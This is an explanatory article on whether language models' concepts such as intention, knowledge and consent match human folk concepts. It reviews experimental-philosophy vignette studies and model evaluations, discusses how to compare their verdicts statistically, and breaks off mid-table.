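# Whether language models' concepts match human concepts, tested through judgments about cases

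## What a concept is and how judgments about cases reveal it

A concept is whatever guides a person or system in sorting cases into those a word applies to and those it does not. A person with the concept of a mop can pick the mops out of a broom cupboard, but may hesitate over a sponge on a stick. The concepts that ordinary speakers use for intention, cause, knowledge or harm are folk concepts, as opposed to the technical definitions in a statute or textbook. Philosophers traditionally studied folk concepts by consulting their own reactions to invented stories. Experimental philosophers present such stories to samples of ordinary people and count the answers. In their encyclopedia entry *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) describe questionnaires as the field's most common method, and questionnaires built on short stories as especially frequent.

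Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same questionnaires, so a researcher can ask whether a model and people use a word with the same concept behind it. The comparison is hard because people's answers, which serve as the standard, vary, and because a model's answers can change when only the phrasing of a question changes, which is easy to mistake for a difference in concepts.

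### The chairman and the environment

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns the word "intentionally". In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan public park one of two stories each. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers "I don't care at all about harming the environment", adds that he only wants profit, and approves the program. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. The help version replaces "harm" with "help" and a "but" with "and", so the chairman doesn't care about helping the environment, and the environment benefits.

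Knobe then asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. In the harm version, 82% of people said he had, compared with 23% in the help version.

Each of these stories is a vignette, a short written case followed by a question about it. The answer to the question is a case judgment. A feature of the case that the experimenter varies is a factor, and the factor in this experiment is whether the side effect is harmful or helpful. The result itself now carries the name of the Knobe effect: people call a harmful side effect intentional more often than a helpful one, though the agent's attitude is the same. (A side effect, in this literature, is a consequence that the agent foresees but does not aim at.)

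Few people had expected this result. Philosophers disagreed about whether one can bring about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele held at the time that one never can, while Michael Bratman held that one sometimes can. Knobe had concluded in 1997, with the psychologist Bertram Malle, that people call an effect intentional only when the agent was trying to produce it. On that account, people should say that neither chairman brought about his side effect intentionally. To check that the result did not depend on details specific to companies and pollution, Knobe gave 42 more people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and says that he does not care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said that he put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said that he took them out intentionally.

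### From a verdict to a concept

A case judgment is an answer about whether a word applies to a case. Drawing a conclusion about a concept from that answer takes two inferences, one much stronger than the other.

One inference is from the difference in answers to its cause. Knobe assigned people to the two versions at random, so the groups should have differed only by chance in age, politics, temper and everything else. If their answers then differ by 59 percentage points, the change in the story caused the difference. This inference is solid, but changing one word can change several things in a reader's mind. Readers may think worse of a chairman who is indifferent to causing harm than of one who is indifferent to helping. Some of the philosophers who have tried to explain the effect think that readers also form further beliefs about his state of mind, so they attribute different attitudes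 to him even though the text describes the same one.

The other inference, from the cause to the concept, has much weaker support. It rests on an assumption that Fischer and Sytsma (2022), in *Projects and Methods of Experimental Philosophy*, take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. The assumption is that anyone who has a concept will be disposed to feel that it applies to the cases it covers and that it does not apply to others. If that holds, a researcher can infer the content of a concept by working out what content would best explain a pattern of judgments. The inference fails when something unrelated to the concept's content influences the judgments. Fischer and Sytsma list several such factors that researchers have examined: verbal differences between equivalent descriptions, the order in which people read the cases, the physical surroundings, and the reader's personality. The encyclopedia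 entry by Sytsma and colleagues makes the same reservation more mildly, noting that a study that asks about a word needs a further inference to reach a conclusion about a concept.

Harmfulness may be part of the folk concept of intentional action, or it may only interfere with people's answers. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, sorts the explanations by whether they refer to our concept of intentional action. A slightly finer division is more useful for the comparison with models.

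On the concept reading, people mean what they say, and their concept of doing something intentionally is partly moral, so it can cover a foreseen harm where it would not cover a foreseen benefit. Knobe is the best-known defender of this view. In the 2003 paper, he also had people rate how much blame or praise the agents deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. They gave an average of 4.8 for blame in the harm versions and 1.4 for praise in the help versions, and the more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to say "intentionally" (a correlation of .53). Knobe suggested that the asymmetry in praise and blame may underlie the asymmetry in the use of the word.

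The same correlation fits the bias reading equally well. Suppose that people's concept requires the agent to aim at the effect, so that by their own standard the answer in the harm version should be "no". But they dislike the chairman and want to blame him, which leads them to answer "yes" mistakenly. Mark Alicke and Thomas Nadelhoffer have both argued that respondents go wrong in some such way.

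The pragmatic reading, which Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed in 2004, explains people's answers by what those answers would imply in conversation. Saying that the first chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, so people who think he deserves blame, and can answer only "yes" or "no", answer "yes". As Knobe observed in a reply, Adams and Steadman accepted that moral considerations affect how people use the word "intentionally", but they questioned what this use reveals about the concept.

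Linguists distinguish competence from performance. Competence is what a speaker knows, the content of the grammar or, in this case, of the concept. Performance is what the speaker produces on a given occasion, which also depends on tiredness, inattention, social pressure and the format of the question. The Knobe effect is part of competence on the concept reading, but part of performance on the bias and pragmatic readings.

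### Trying to cancel the effect

The pragmatic reading is the easiest of these to test. If people say "intentionally" only because they have no other way to condemn the chairman, giving them another way should remove the effect. Several attempts to do this failed before Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported a success in 2021. Their participants read the harm version and rated a single statement that the chairman did not intentionally harm the environment, but that he knowingly harmed it, is morally responsible and should be blamed. They tended to agree, about as much as readers of the help version agreed that the chairman had not helped intentionally.

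In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler point out that people can agree with a long statement without agreeing with its first clause. They ran three experiments with the harm version that separated the clauses.

- 67 people ranked four statements, one for each combination of "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with "responsible" or "not responsible". All of them could condemn the chairman without calling the harm intentional. Even so, 52% ranked "intentionally, and responsible" first, against 21% for "not intentionally, but responsible".
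- 250 people rated the same statements for agreement, some rating all four and some only one. If the pragmatic reading were right, the people who saw all four should have been less ready to agree that he acted intentionally, because they had another outlet. The ratings hardly differed.
- 54 people rated a statement of the chairman's responsibility and afterwards, separately, the statement that he harmed the environment intentionally. Not one of them affirmed the responsibility and denied the intention.

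The samples are small and came from an online advertisement for a free personality test, but the experiments test the pragmatic reading in different ways, and each counts against it. They show that most people who say "intentionally" are not merely being careful about how they sound. They don't count against the bias reading, because a person whose anger distorts her verdict will still give the distorted verdict even if she has other ways to express that anger.

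Oddly, 25 of the 50 people who rated all four statements agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and is responsible, and that he did not harm it intentionally but is responsible. Sytsma and colleagues offer more than one explanation and say they disagree among themselves. The explanation most relevant to comparing models with people is that "intentionally" may have a wide sense and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, doing something knowingly and in a way that earns blame is enough. The narrow sense requires wanting the result or choosing it as a means to something else. The word "but" may lead readers to the narrow sense. This explanation fits an earlier study by Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski, in which people who said that the chairman did not act intentionally tended to cite his motives, while those who said that he did tended to cite what he knew. If the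 word has two senses, a person or model that gives the minority answer may be using the other sense rather than an unusual concept.

### How steady are the human answers?

The human figures usually used for comparison with a model on the chairman case still come from Knobe's survey of 78 people in one park, where 82% said that the chairman acted intentionally in the harm version and 23% said so in the help version. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population, as part of a large household survey. In the harm version, 90.5% said that the chairman acted intentionally, a higher share than any earlier study of the original case had found. In the help version, 7.5% said so. The gap between the versions was 83 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's study.

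This result supports the effect but leaves its size uncertain. Part of the gap between 59 and 83 may be noise, since the margins of error in about half of the earlier studies overlap with the German ones. Sampling may also contribute, because the earlier studies all used convenience samples. So may the wording, because Schmidt-Petri and colleagues shortened the story to fit the survey's word limit and translated "intentionally" as *absichtlich*, though they see no reason to think that the German word works differently. Nobody knows how much of the 24-point gap comes from differences between the people surveyed and how much from the questionnaire, and this problem is worse when a model's answers differ from people's.

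The effect also differs in strength within Germany. Other things being equal, the gap between the versions was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among people in managerial positions than among others. Second-generation immigrants did not differ from natives. At the extremes, the regression predicts 71% "yes" in the harm version and 43% in the help version for men who are first-generation immigrants, belong to a religious community and have a child under nine. For native-born women in managerial posts without a religious affiliation, it predicts 97% and 1%. These predictions are weak evidence, because few respondents belong to such narrow groups, and Schmidt-Petri and colleagues describe the whole analysis as exploratory, with no correction for the number of comparisons. Overall, answers depended almost entirely on which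 version a person read and very little on personal traits.

They suggest that the effect might be weaker among the immigrants because of different moral norms or weaker command of German. On the concept reading, different moral norms could change the verdict because the concept is sensitive to them. Weaker command of German would be a matter of performance, but the percentages would look the same in either case.

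#### Knowing and being right

Verdicts on intention are fairly uniform by the standards of the field, and verdicts on knowledge vary more. An old theory holds that knowledge is true belief with good justification. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described cases that seem to refute the theory, and philosophers have produced variations on them ever since. In one of the simplest, a woman glances at a clock at ten past three and believes the time it shows. The clock is broken but happens to have stopped at ten past three. Her belief is true, and she had every reason to trust the clock, but most philosophers think she clearly does not know the time.

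Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, tested whether other people share this judgment. They gave 208 Canadian undergraduates a range of such stories, along with ordinary cases of true belief, cases of false belief, and cases in which nothing is wrong but the text mentions that something could be (the clock works, but clocks sometimes break and she has not checked this one). They asked whether the character knew the thing in question. Students who said yes then chose between saying that she knows and saying that she feels like she knows but doesn't actually know. The table gives the share of answers in which students said the character knew at both steps.

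| Type of story | Firm ascription of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Ordinary true belief | 75.3% |
| Mere mention of a possible error | 41.5% |
| Gettier case | 35.4% |
| False belief | 14.3% |

The students rated the beliefs in the Gettier cases as well justified, with an average of 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, but mostly declined to call them knowledge. Nagel and colleagues conclude that lay people share philosophers' distinction between knowledge and justified true belief.

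The result depended a good deal on the two-step question, though. At the first step, 59% of the scored answers to Gettier cases were "yes, she knows", and the majority went against knowledge only after the follow-up. Nagel and colleagues had a good reason to ask it, because people do use "know" loosely, as when someone says that he just knew his team would win and then it lost. Answers had also varied with the wording or the story in earlier studies. One found people readier to deny knowledge when the options were "really knows" and "only believes" than when they were "knows" and "does not know". Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman tried seven stories in 2012, and participants denied knowledge in only two. A 2001 study reported that most Western students denied knowledge in a certain Gettier case while most East Asian and South Asian students granted it. Nagel and colleagues did not find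 this difference when they used the same story, although they warn that many of their minority students may have grown up in Canada.

The bottom row of the table shows how much of a percentage can reflect how people performed on the task rather than their concept. Nearly everyone who has written on the subject agrees that one cannot know what is false, yet one answer in seven firmly attributed knowledge of a falsehood. Nagel and colleagues suspect that this happened because the stories were long and confusing, some students passed the comprehension questions by guessing, and people tend to say yes. They do not infer that a seventh of their students have an eccentric concept. Their suspicions are reasonable, but anybody can protect a theory by blaming awkward answers on performance, so the explanation needs its own evidence, such as answers that improve when the story gets shorter. The same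 standard has to apply to people and models. If a tired student's odd verdict isn't evidence about her concept, a model's odd verdict on a long and confusing prompt may not be evidence about the model's concept either.

#### Two minds about one case

Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that the typical person feels pulled both ways on the traditional questions of philosophy, so when 60% of people give one answer and 40% another, they usually aren't split into two distinct camps.

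One of his examples is a town that forbids making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. Her singing violates the rule's text but not its purpose. In a 2023 study of rules like this, each participant judged four cases, and most followed the text in some cases and the purpose in others.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person could have a clear reaction to each case but react differently from case to case. Knobe considers such an account, on which a person has, for instance, a 65% chance of a text-based reaction to any given case, and says he knows of no research that has tested it. He finds more direct evidence in the ship of Theseus, a case in which an owner replaces every plank of a ship over the years, keeps the old planks, and finally builds a second ship from them. In a survey across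 22 countries, people had to choose which ship was the original, and in about half of the samples between 60% and 70% chose the one with the new planks. When Vilius Dranseika later added the options "both" and "neither", most participants chose "both". His options asked what it "makes sense to say", which is a lower standard than what is true, but participants' comments support Knobe's interpretation, since they describe seeing both sides and being unable to settle.

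He calls the evidence indirect and inconclusive, and he restricts the claim to questions that philosophers have debated for a very long time, so it doesn't cover ordinary objects such as mops. For those long-debated questions, the claim affects how to interpret percentages. If 65% of people answer "yes", about two thirds may hold one view, or nearly everyone may hold both views and some further process, such as a wish to answer as others would, may determine their answer. A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

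### Putting the cases to a language model

People give language models instructions in ordinary words, such as to avoid harm or to pass on records only with the patient's consent, and rely on the models to sort cases as they would. Most of the content of these instructions depends on concepts that the writer assumes the model shares. Suppose a company tells a model that manages its purchasing never to harm a supplier intentionally, and the model finds a delivery schedule that would save money but foreseeably ruin one small supplier. Judging by the chairman experiments, most people would call that harm intentional if the company adopted the schedule. A model whose concept of intentional harm covers only the effects an agent aims at would treat the schedule as permitted. "Consent" raises similar trouble, because a patient may have signed a form unread or agreed while sedated, and the instruction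 doesn't cover either case.

To test how a model uses such words, a researcher gives it a prompt, a text containing the vignette, the question and usually some directions on how to answer. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, so researchers run it many times, perhaps a hundred, and record the share of each answer.

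This share depends partly on a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. If the model assigns the scores $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$ to two possible answers, and all others are negligible, the probability of "yes" at temperature $T$ is

$$P(yes) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{yes} - z_{no})/T}}$$

When the scores differ by 1, the model answers "yes" in 73% of runs at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperatures close to zero, it answers "yes" every time, although the model and the vignette haven't changed. The spread across a hundred runs of one model is therefore a different kind of quantity from the spread across a hundred people, and a match between the two percentages can be a coincidence that depends on the temperature chosen. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The random draws then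 affect the reasoning too, so the formula alone no longer describes the final answer.

The model's stage of training also matters. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text, using a very large collection of it, so it continues a vignette and question as a similar document might. A fine-tuned model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and suit users. All the chatbots that the public uses are fine-tuned. When the two models give different verdicts on the same vignette, the further training is the likely cause, and a researcher who has tested only the fine-tuned model cannot tell what it had learned from the text alone.

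### Four things that "match" can mean

Researchers who report that a model's concept matches the human one may mean any of several findings, and the weaker findings do not guarantee the stronger ones.

The least demanding way for a model's concept to match the human one is for the model to give the same verdicts on the same cases. It would say that the chairman who harms acted intentionally and that the chairman who helps did not. Researchers have tested models on these exact cases. But the training text may well include famous vignettes along with the published results, so a model could reproduce the human answer from memory.

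A closer match requires the same factors to affect the verdicts with the same weights, where a factor's weight is how much it changes the verdicts. For harmfulness in the chairman case, the weight was 59 percentage points in Manhattan and 83 in Germany. These two groups of people gave the same majority verdicts but appear to differ in their weights. A model with a weight of 70 would fall between them, and one with a weight of 10 would be far from both.

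Agreement on cases that differ from the old ones in subject, setting and vocabulary is much better evidence of a shared concept than any amount of agreement on Knobe's chairman, provided that the cases are new to the model as well as to the researcher. A system that answered "intentional" whenever the word "harm" appeared would match the human majority on both versions of the chairman story, and the factor would have, if anything, too much weight in its answers. But it would fail on the lieutenant's story, where soldiers come under fire and die without anybody using the word "harm".

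In the most demanding sense, a model's concept matches a human one only if the same internal process produces the verdicts of both. Two pupils can answer every multiplication in a book correctly, one from memorised tables and the other by repeated addition, and nobody could tell the difference from their answers alone. Many purposes don't require this kind of match. A company that wants its instructions followed can be content with a model that sorts every case correctly by a process unlike a human's. But no test covers every case, and knowing the process is one of the few grounds for trusting a model on the untested ones.

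The dispute about the chairman affects all of these comparisons. If the concept reading is right, a model that answers "no" in the harm version lacks part of the folk concept. If the bias reading is right, the model may have the folk concept and apply it without the anger that misleads people, and a model that answered "yes" would have copied a human mistake. If the pragmatic reading were right after all, the model would only have missed that "no" suggests an excuse. Researchers have begun to look for the answer inside the models, and have traced the Knobe effect to particular layers, the successive stages of a model's computation. There is no settled account of the human process to compare with this finding.

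## Comparing verdicts: correlation, agreement and spread

The simplest and most common test of whether a model shares a human concept is to give it vignettes that people have already judged and compare the answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and complain that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

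Researchers can compare a model's verdicts with people's in several ways. They can check whether the majority answers agree, whether the average answers rise and fall together from case to case, whether the averages are equal, or whether the answers are equally spread out. A model can do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Turning an experiment into a prompt

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70b. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the results are out of date, but researchers still use much the same methods.

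For each experiment, they gave each model the original stories and questions and collected 100 responses per model, divided among the versions of the story. They collected 200 for an experiment on consent, which had nine versions. Every response came from a new conversation, but where human participants had judged several cases in a row, the prompt also included the model's earlier answers.

The model received a system message, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that described it as an artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes on psychological scales. It was told to return only a number, without explaining its reasoning. It was not asked to imitate a person or to guess what people would say, so the numbers are the model's own verdicts. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this one gave its numbers without doing so.

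After a few trials, Almeida and colleagues set the temperature to 1.2 for GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 2. On scales from 0 to 1, they set it to 0.95 for Gemini Pro and 0.85 for the other two models. They set GPT-4's above the default of 1 because earlier research and their own first attempts had produced answers that hardly varied. They concede that the settings could explain some of the differences between models. Where GPT-4 still gave uniform answers, though, it did so despite a temperature chosen to increase variation.

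Some responses were unusable. GPT-4 nearly always returned a number, but Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 often wrote paragraphs instead. In an experiment on deception, 73% of Claude's answers and all of Llama's were invalid. Claude gave no valid answers about consent to sex, and in one experiment only 28 of Gemini Pro's 100 responses were usable. This matters most when a model refuses or fails to rate particular cases, rather than failing at random, because the results then leave those cases out.

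### The chairman in every run

Each model rated how much blame or praise the chairman in Knobe's story deserved, then answered whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered that he acted intentionally in every harm run and in no help run. Llama 2 also gave that answer more often in harm runs than in help runs, but the gap was smaller.

All four models reproduced the Knobe effect, and three of them were unanimous on both versions, which produced the largest possible gap, 100 percentage points. That is 41 points more than the gap Knobe found in a Manhattan park, but only 17 points more than the gap in the German survey of 2026. Neither group of people was unanimous on either version.

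The blame and praise ratings complicate this. Claude 2.1 rated the helpful chairman exactly 3 out of 6 for praise in every run, and the difference between harm and help affected its ratings much less than it affected those of people or the other models. Yet it always called the harm intentional and never the help. Knobe had suggested that the asymmetry in blame and praise may underlie the asymmetry in the use of "intentionally". If that were so for Claude, one would expect its verdicts on intention to be less sharply divided. An obvious alternative explanation is that Claude was reproducing the published results from memory, as Almeida and colleagues acknowledge.

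Memory cannot easily explain their results on deception, because the human study, by Neele Engelmann, was still an unpublished manuscript. Engelmann wrote three stories, each in three versions, in which deceiving someone was meant to look forbidden, permissible or obligatory. In one story, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The son is dead, but the doctor wants her to believe he is fine. In the forbidden version, the doctor cannot be bothered to comfort an upset patient. In the permissible version, she has less than an hour to live and he wants her to die in peace. In the obligatory version, a woman recovering from a heart attack asks her sister the same question. The son has broken his leg, and hearing about it would kill her.

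Most people chose the expected answer in all nine cases, and GPT-4 largely did too. It differed most clearly in the obligatory cases, where it was less likely than people to answer that deception was required. Almeida and colleagues speculate that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to disapprove of deception, but they had no data to test this.

### The correct-answer effect

Between 10% and 40% of Engelmann's participants departed from the expected answer, depending on the case, while GPT-4 gave the same answer on every run in six of the nine cases. A model shows the correct-answer effect when it answers this uniformly on a question that divides people. The name comes from Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, who reported in 2023 that an earlier OpenAI model answered questions about politics and moral philosophy about as uniformly as people would answer "What is 2 + 2?"

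Almeida and colleagues measured variation by the standard deviation of the answers to each version of a story (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average). With "forbidden" coded as 0, "permissible" as 1 and "obligatory" as 2, the average standard deviation in the deception stories was 0.53 for people, 0.30 for Gemini Pro and 0.16 for GPT-4. Low variation also appeared outside the stories. When asked to place themselves between left-wing and right-wing, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 chose "moderate" every time.

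Models of this kind often give uniform answers, but one experiment about rules, such as speed limits, was an exception. It varied whether somebody violated the rule's text, whether he violated its purpose, and whether that purpose was morally good. The average standard deviation was 1.36 for the models and 1.58 for people, so the models' answers varied almost as much as people's.

A run of identical answers is easy to overinterpret. If a model answers "yes" 50 times out of 50, its probability of answering "yes" is very likely above 94%, since a probability of 0.94 would produce such a run only about one time in twenty ($0.94^{50} \approx 0.05$). That is a strong preference for one answer, but a person who judged the chairman 50 times, with her memory wiped in between, might well give the same verdict every time.

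So the correct-answer effect alone does not establish a difference in concepts, because a model can have the concept that most people have and apply it consistently. The effect would be stronger evidence of a difference if Knobe is right that the typical person feels drawn to both sides of long-standing philosophical questions. A model that always gives the same answer would then differ from the typical individual as well as from the group.

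The cause of the uniformity is also unclear. Almeida and colleagues suspect some feature of the architecture that all four models share. But they also report that all four were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's ratings of its answers, and this training could explain the uniformity instead. They had no access to the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Testing the pretrained versions would be the natural way to separate the two explanations, but they did not do this.

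### Why a correlation of 0.95 is not agreement

Most comparisons report a correlation. A researcher averages the answers to each version of each story, separately for people and for the model, and calculates how closely the two sets of averages rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means the paired averages lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Almeida and colleagues did not calculate a correlation for the chairman story, because it has only two versions and any two points lie on a straight line. For the other experiments on case judgments, except one on causation, they found the following correlations.

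| Experiment | Averages compared | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 9 | 0.96 | too few answers | 0.82 | no valid answers |
| Breaking a rule | 31 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Hindsight, one outcome shown | 12 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Hindsight, both outcomes shown | 12 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Consent | 9 | 0.58 | left out | 0.13 | 0.39 |

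*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports the most widely discussed correlation of this kind. The researchers took scenarios from five published papers, with actions ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from a car, and had the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 rate each on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The prompt included 16 rated scenarios as examples. Over the remaining 464, the model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95. The researchers also checked whether the model had memorised the scenarios and found no sign that this explained the result. They had expected the model to do badly. They call the finding "just one anecdote" and suggest that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend so much on obvious features, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable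 victim.

A correlation this high leaves room for a good deal of disagreement. Suppose that people rate four cases at 2, 3, 4 and 5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and that a model rates them at 1, 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{s_{xy}}{s_x s_y}$$

where $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two lists and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations. It comes out at exactly 1, because the model's average is always twice the human average minus 3, and any straight line that slopes upwards gives the same result. Yet the two agree on only one case out of four. They differ by 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, which is 1 point on average. On the last case, people mildly agree and the model agrees as strongly as the scale permits.

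Other measures do register the difference. One is simply the average distance between the two lists. Another is the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

which reaches 1 only if the two lists are identical. In the invented example it is 0.77.

The choice of cases also affects the correlation. Suppose a model's ratings differ from the human averages by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the cases range from cruelty to rescue, so that the human averages have a standard deviation of 2.5, the correlation is about 0.95. If the researcher keeps only cases of middling seriousness, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same errors give a correlation of about 0.71. A model can get a high correlation on a set that includes both theft and heroism by telling them apart, which is only a coarse test of a concept. The disagreements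 that Dillion and colleagues mention involve subtler cases. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team and the model did not, while the model judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier work had supplied some of the 464 scenarios, has since made the point with data. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), he and his colleagues compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations with predictions by text-davinci-003, which Dillion and colleagues had used, and the later GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations. As in the invented example, the models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human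 Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) challenged Dillion and colleagues' result by rewording some of the scenarios.

### Exaggerated effects, and one outright mismatch

The models that Almeida and colleagues tested often showed the same effects as people, but more strongly, and hindsight is the clearest case. If two friends each drive home equally drunk and one hits a pedestrian, people tend to judge him more harshly than his friend, partly because the accident makes them think it was likely all along. In an experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń, participants who read about a bad outcome rated it as more probable, and the person's conduct as more negligent, more blameworthy and deserving of more punishment, than participants who read that nothing happened.

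Psychologists often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The largest value among people was 0.83. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the values ran from 1.43 to 5.97. Part of the increase comes from dividing by a smaller standard deviation, which averaged 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. A one-point difference therefore gives a d of 1.14 for the models and 0.62 for people, so the division alone would roughly double an effect on average. The largest effect among the models was about seven times the largest among people, so either the models' averages were also further apart or their answers in those conditions hardly varied. A report that models "exaggerate" an effect is ambiguous unless it gives the raw difference as well as d.

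In a second version, participants read both outcomes before they judged. People then mostly judged the lucky and the unlucky person alike, except on blame and punishment. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro went further, showing no significant difference on probability, recklessness or negligence. In Claude 2.1 most differences shrank but stayed large, while in Llama 2 most grew. Although these patterns are incompatible, all four models' answers correlated with the human answers at 0.82 or more.

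In the rule experiment also, the model with the closest averages to people's did not have the same pattern of results. All four models gave more weight to a rule's purpose when the purpose was good, as people did. GPT-4's averages were by far the closest, with a correlation of 0.92. But a further rating of whether the character "did a bad thing" accounted for the influence of good and bad purposes in people and not in GPT-4. Gemini Pro was the only model with the same pattern of significant results as people, although its correlation was only 0.62.

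On consent, the models' ratings did not even correlate with people's. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers had written vignettes about medical treatment, sex and a police search of a home, in which someone agrees after careful thought, agrees without thinking it through although she could have, or agrees while unable to think it through. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the validity of the consent at 5.98, 6.38 and 4.78 respectively. Failing to reflect when able to did not lower people's ratings, but it did lower the models'. Llama 2's average over all cases was 2.22, which amounts to denying that capable adults who have thought carefully can consent. GPT-4's average was 6.18, slightly above the human average.

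The correlations for consent are weak evidence. GPT-4's figure of 0.58 is based on only nine averages, and its margin of error runs from -0.14 to 0.90, so the true correlation could be anything from slightly negative to very strong. The difference in direction between the conditions is better evidence. The models' verdicts are closer than people's to the received view in philosophy and law, on which valid consent has to be autonomous. A model that has learned the word partly from textbooks may have a more technical concept of consent than ordinary people do. Almeida and colleagues do not test that explanation.

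### Do current models still do this?

The best recent evidence comes from Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They ran seven of these both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of the vignettes in ten separate sessions at temperature 1.

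In one case, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that Patient B smoked, drank heavily, took drugs or ate badly, which can damage the kidneys. When asked whether B is responsible for that behaviour, humans averaged 4.42 on a five-point scale and the 19 model configurations averaged 4.43. This match is limited evidence of agreement because both averages are near the top of the scale, where there is little room to differ. The models' average also fell to about 4.0 when Hosseini and colleagues put each question in a separate conversation.

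Asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and 29.2% preferred to decide randomly. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials. That figure fell to 64% when the question was asked on its own, and the models still preferred to decide randomly when the option was worded as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance". Llama 4 Scout was one of the exceptions, but it also differed from people because it chose Patient A in almost every trial.

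This question does not ask whether a word applies to a case, so a different answer need not reflect a different concept of responsibility. A model could share the human concept but disagree with people about what should follow from it. Hosseini and colleagues favour this reading. In a follow-up with five configurations, nearly all the responses that rated B highly responsible but still chose at random acknowledged his responsibility and then set it aside for fairness. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a coarse keyword search sorted the responses and two of the five configurations gave an explanation written for the user instead of their reasoning. The models also applied some words differently from people. They agreed less that missing the kidney was B's own fault (2.9 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale) and more that deciding on the basis of his behaviour would be unfair (5.6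 against 3.9).

The models' answers still tend to be uniform. On every question, at least half of the configurations gave their most common rating in at least 63% of answers to a given version, and depending on the question, that figure was as high as 84%. Answering at random would give 20% on the five-point scale and 14% on the seven-point one. Many configurations were nearly unanimous on the kidney case, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without written reasoning chose the random option in every trial. In 2023, the models were unanimous on the chairman case for the answer that most people give, but here they were nearly unanimous for one that only a minority give. A unanimous answer doesn't necessarily carry over to a similar case. When the operation was a hip replacement, where smoking hinders recovery but does not cause the illness, the same Haiku model gave the treatment to Patient A in 85% of trials.

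It is less clear whether current models exaggerate human effects. Hosseini and colleagues varied whether Patient B had stopped the behaviour after his diagnosis and, in other vignettes, whether he could have known of the risk. The table gives the change in average ratings. For people, the figures on knowledge are the largest difference between any two of three conditions.

| Change to the vignette | Question about Patient B | People | Models |
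|---|---|---|---|
| He stopped after diagnosis (5-point scale) | Responsible for the behaviour | -0.08 | -0.11 |
| | Responsible for the illness | -0.33 | -0.46 |
| | Responsible for not getting the kidney | -0.79 | -0.89 |
| He had no access to knowledge of the risk (7-point scale) | Responsible for the behaviour | at most 0.03 | -2.51 |
| | Responsible for the illness | at most 0.41 | -2.99 |
| | At fault for not getting the kidney | at most 0.61 | -2.37 |

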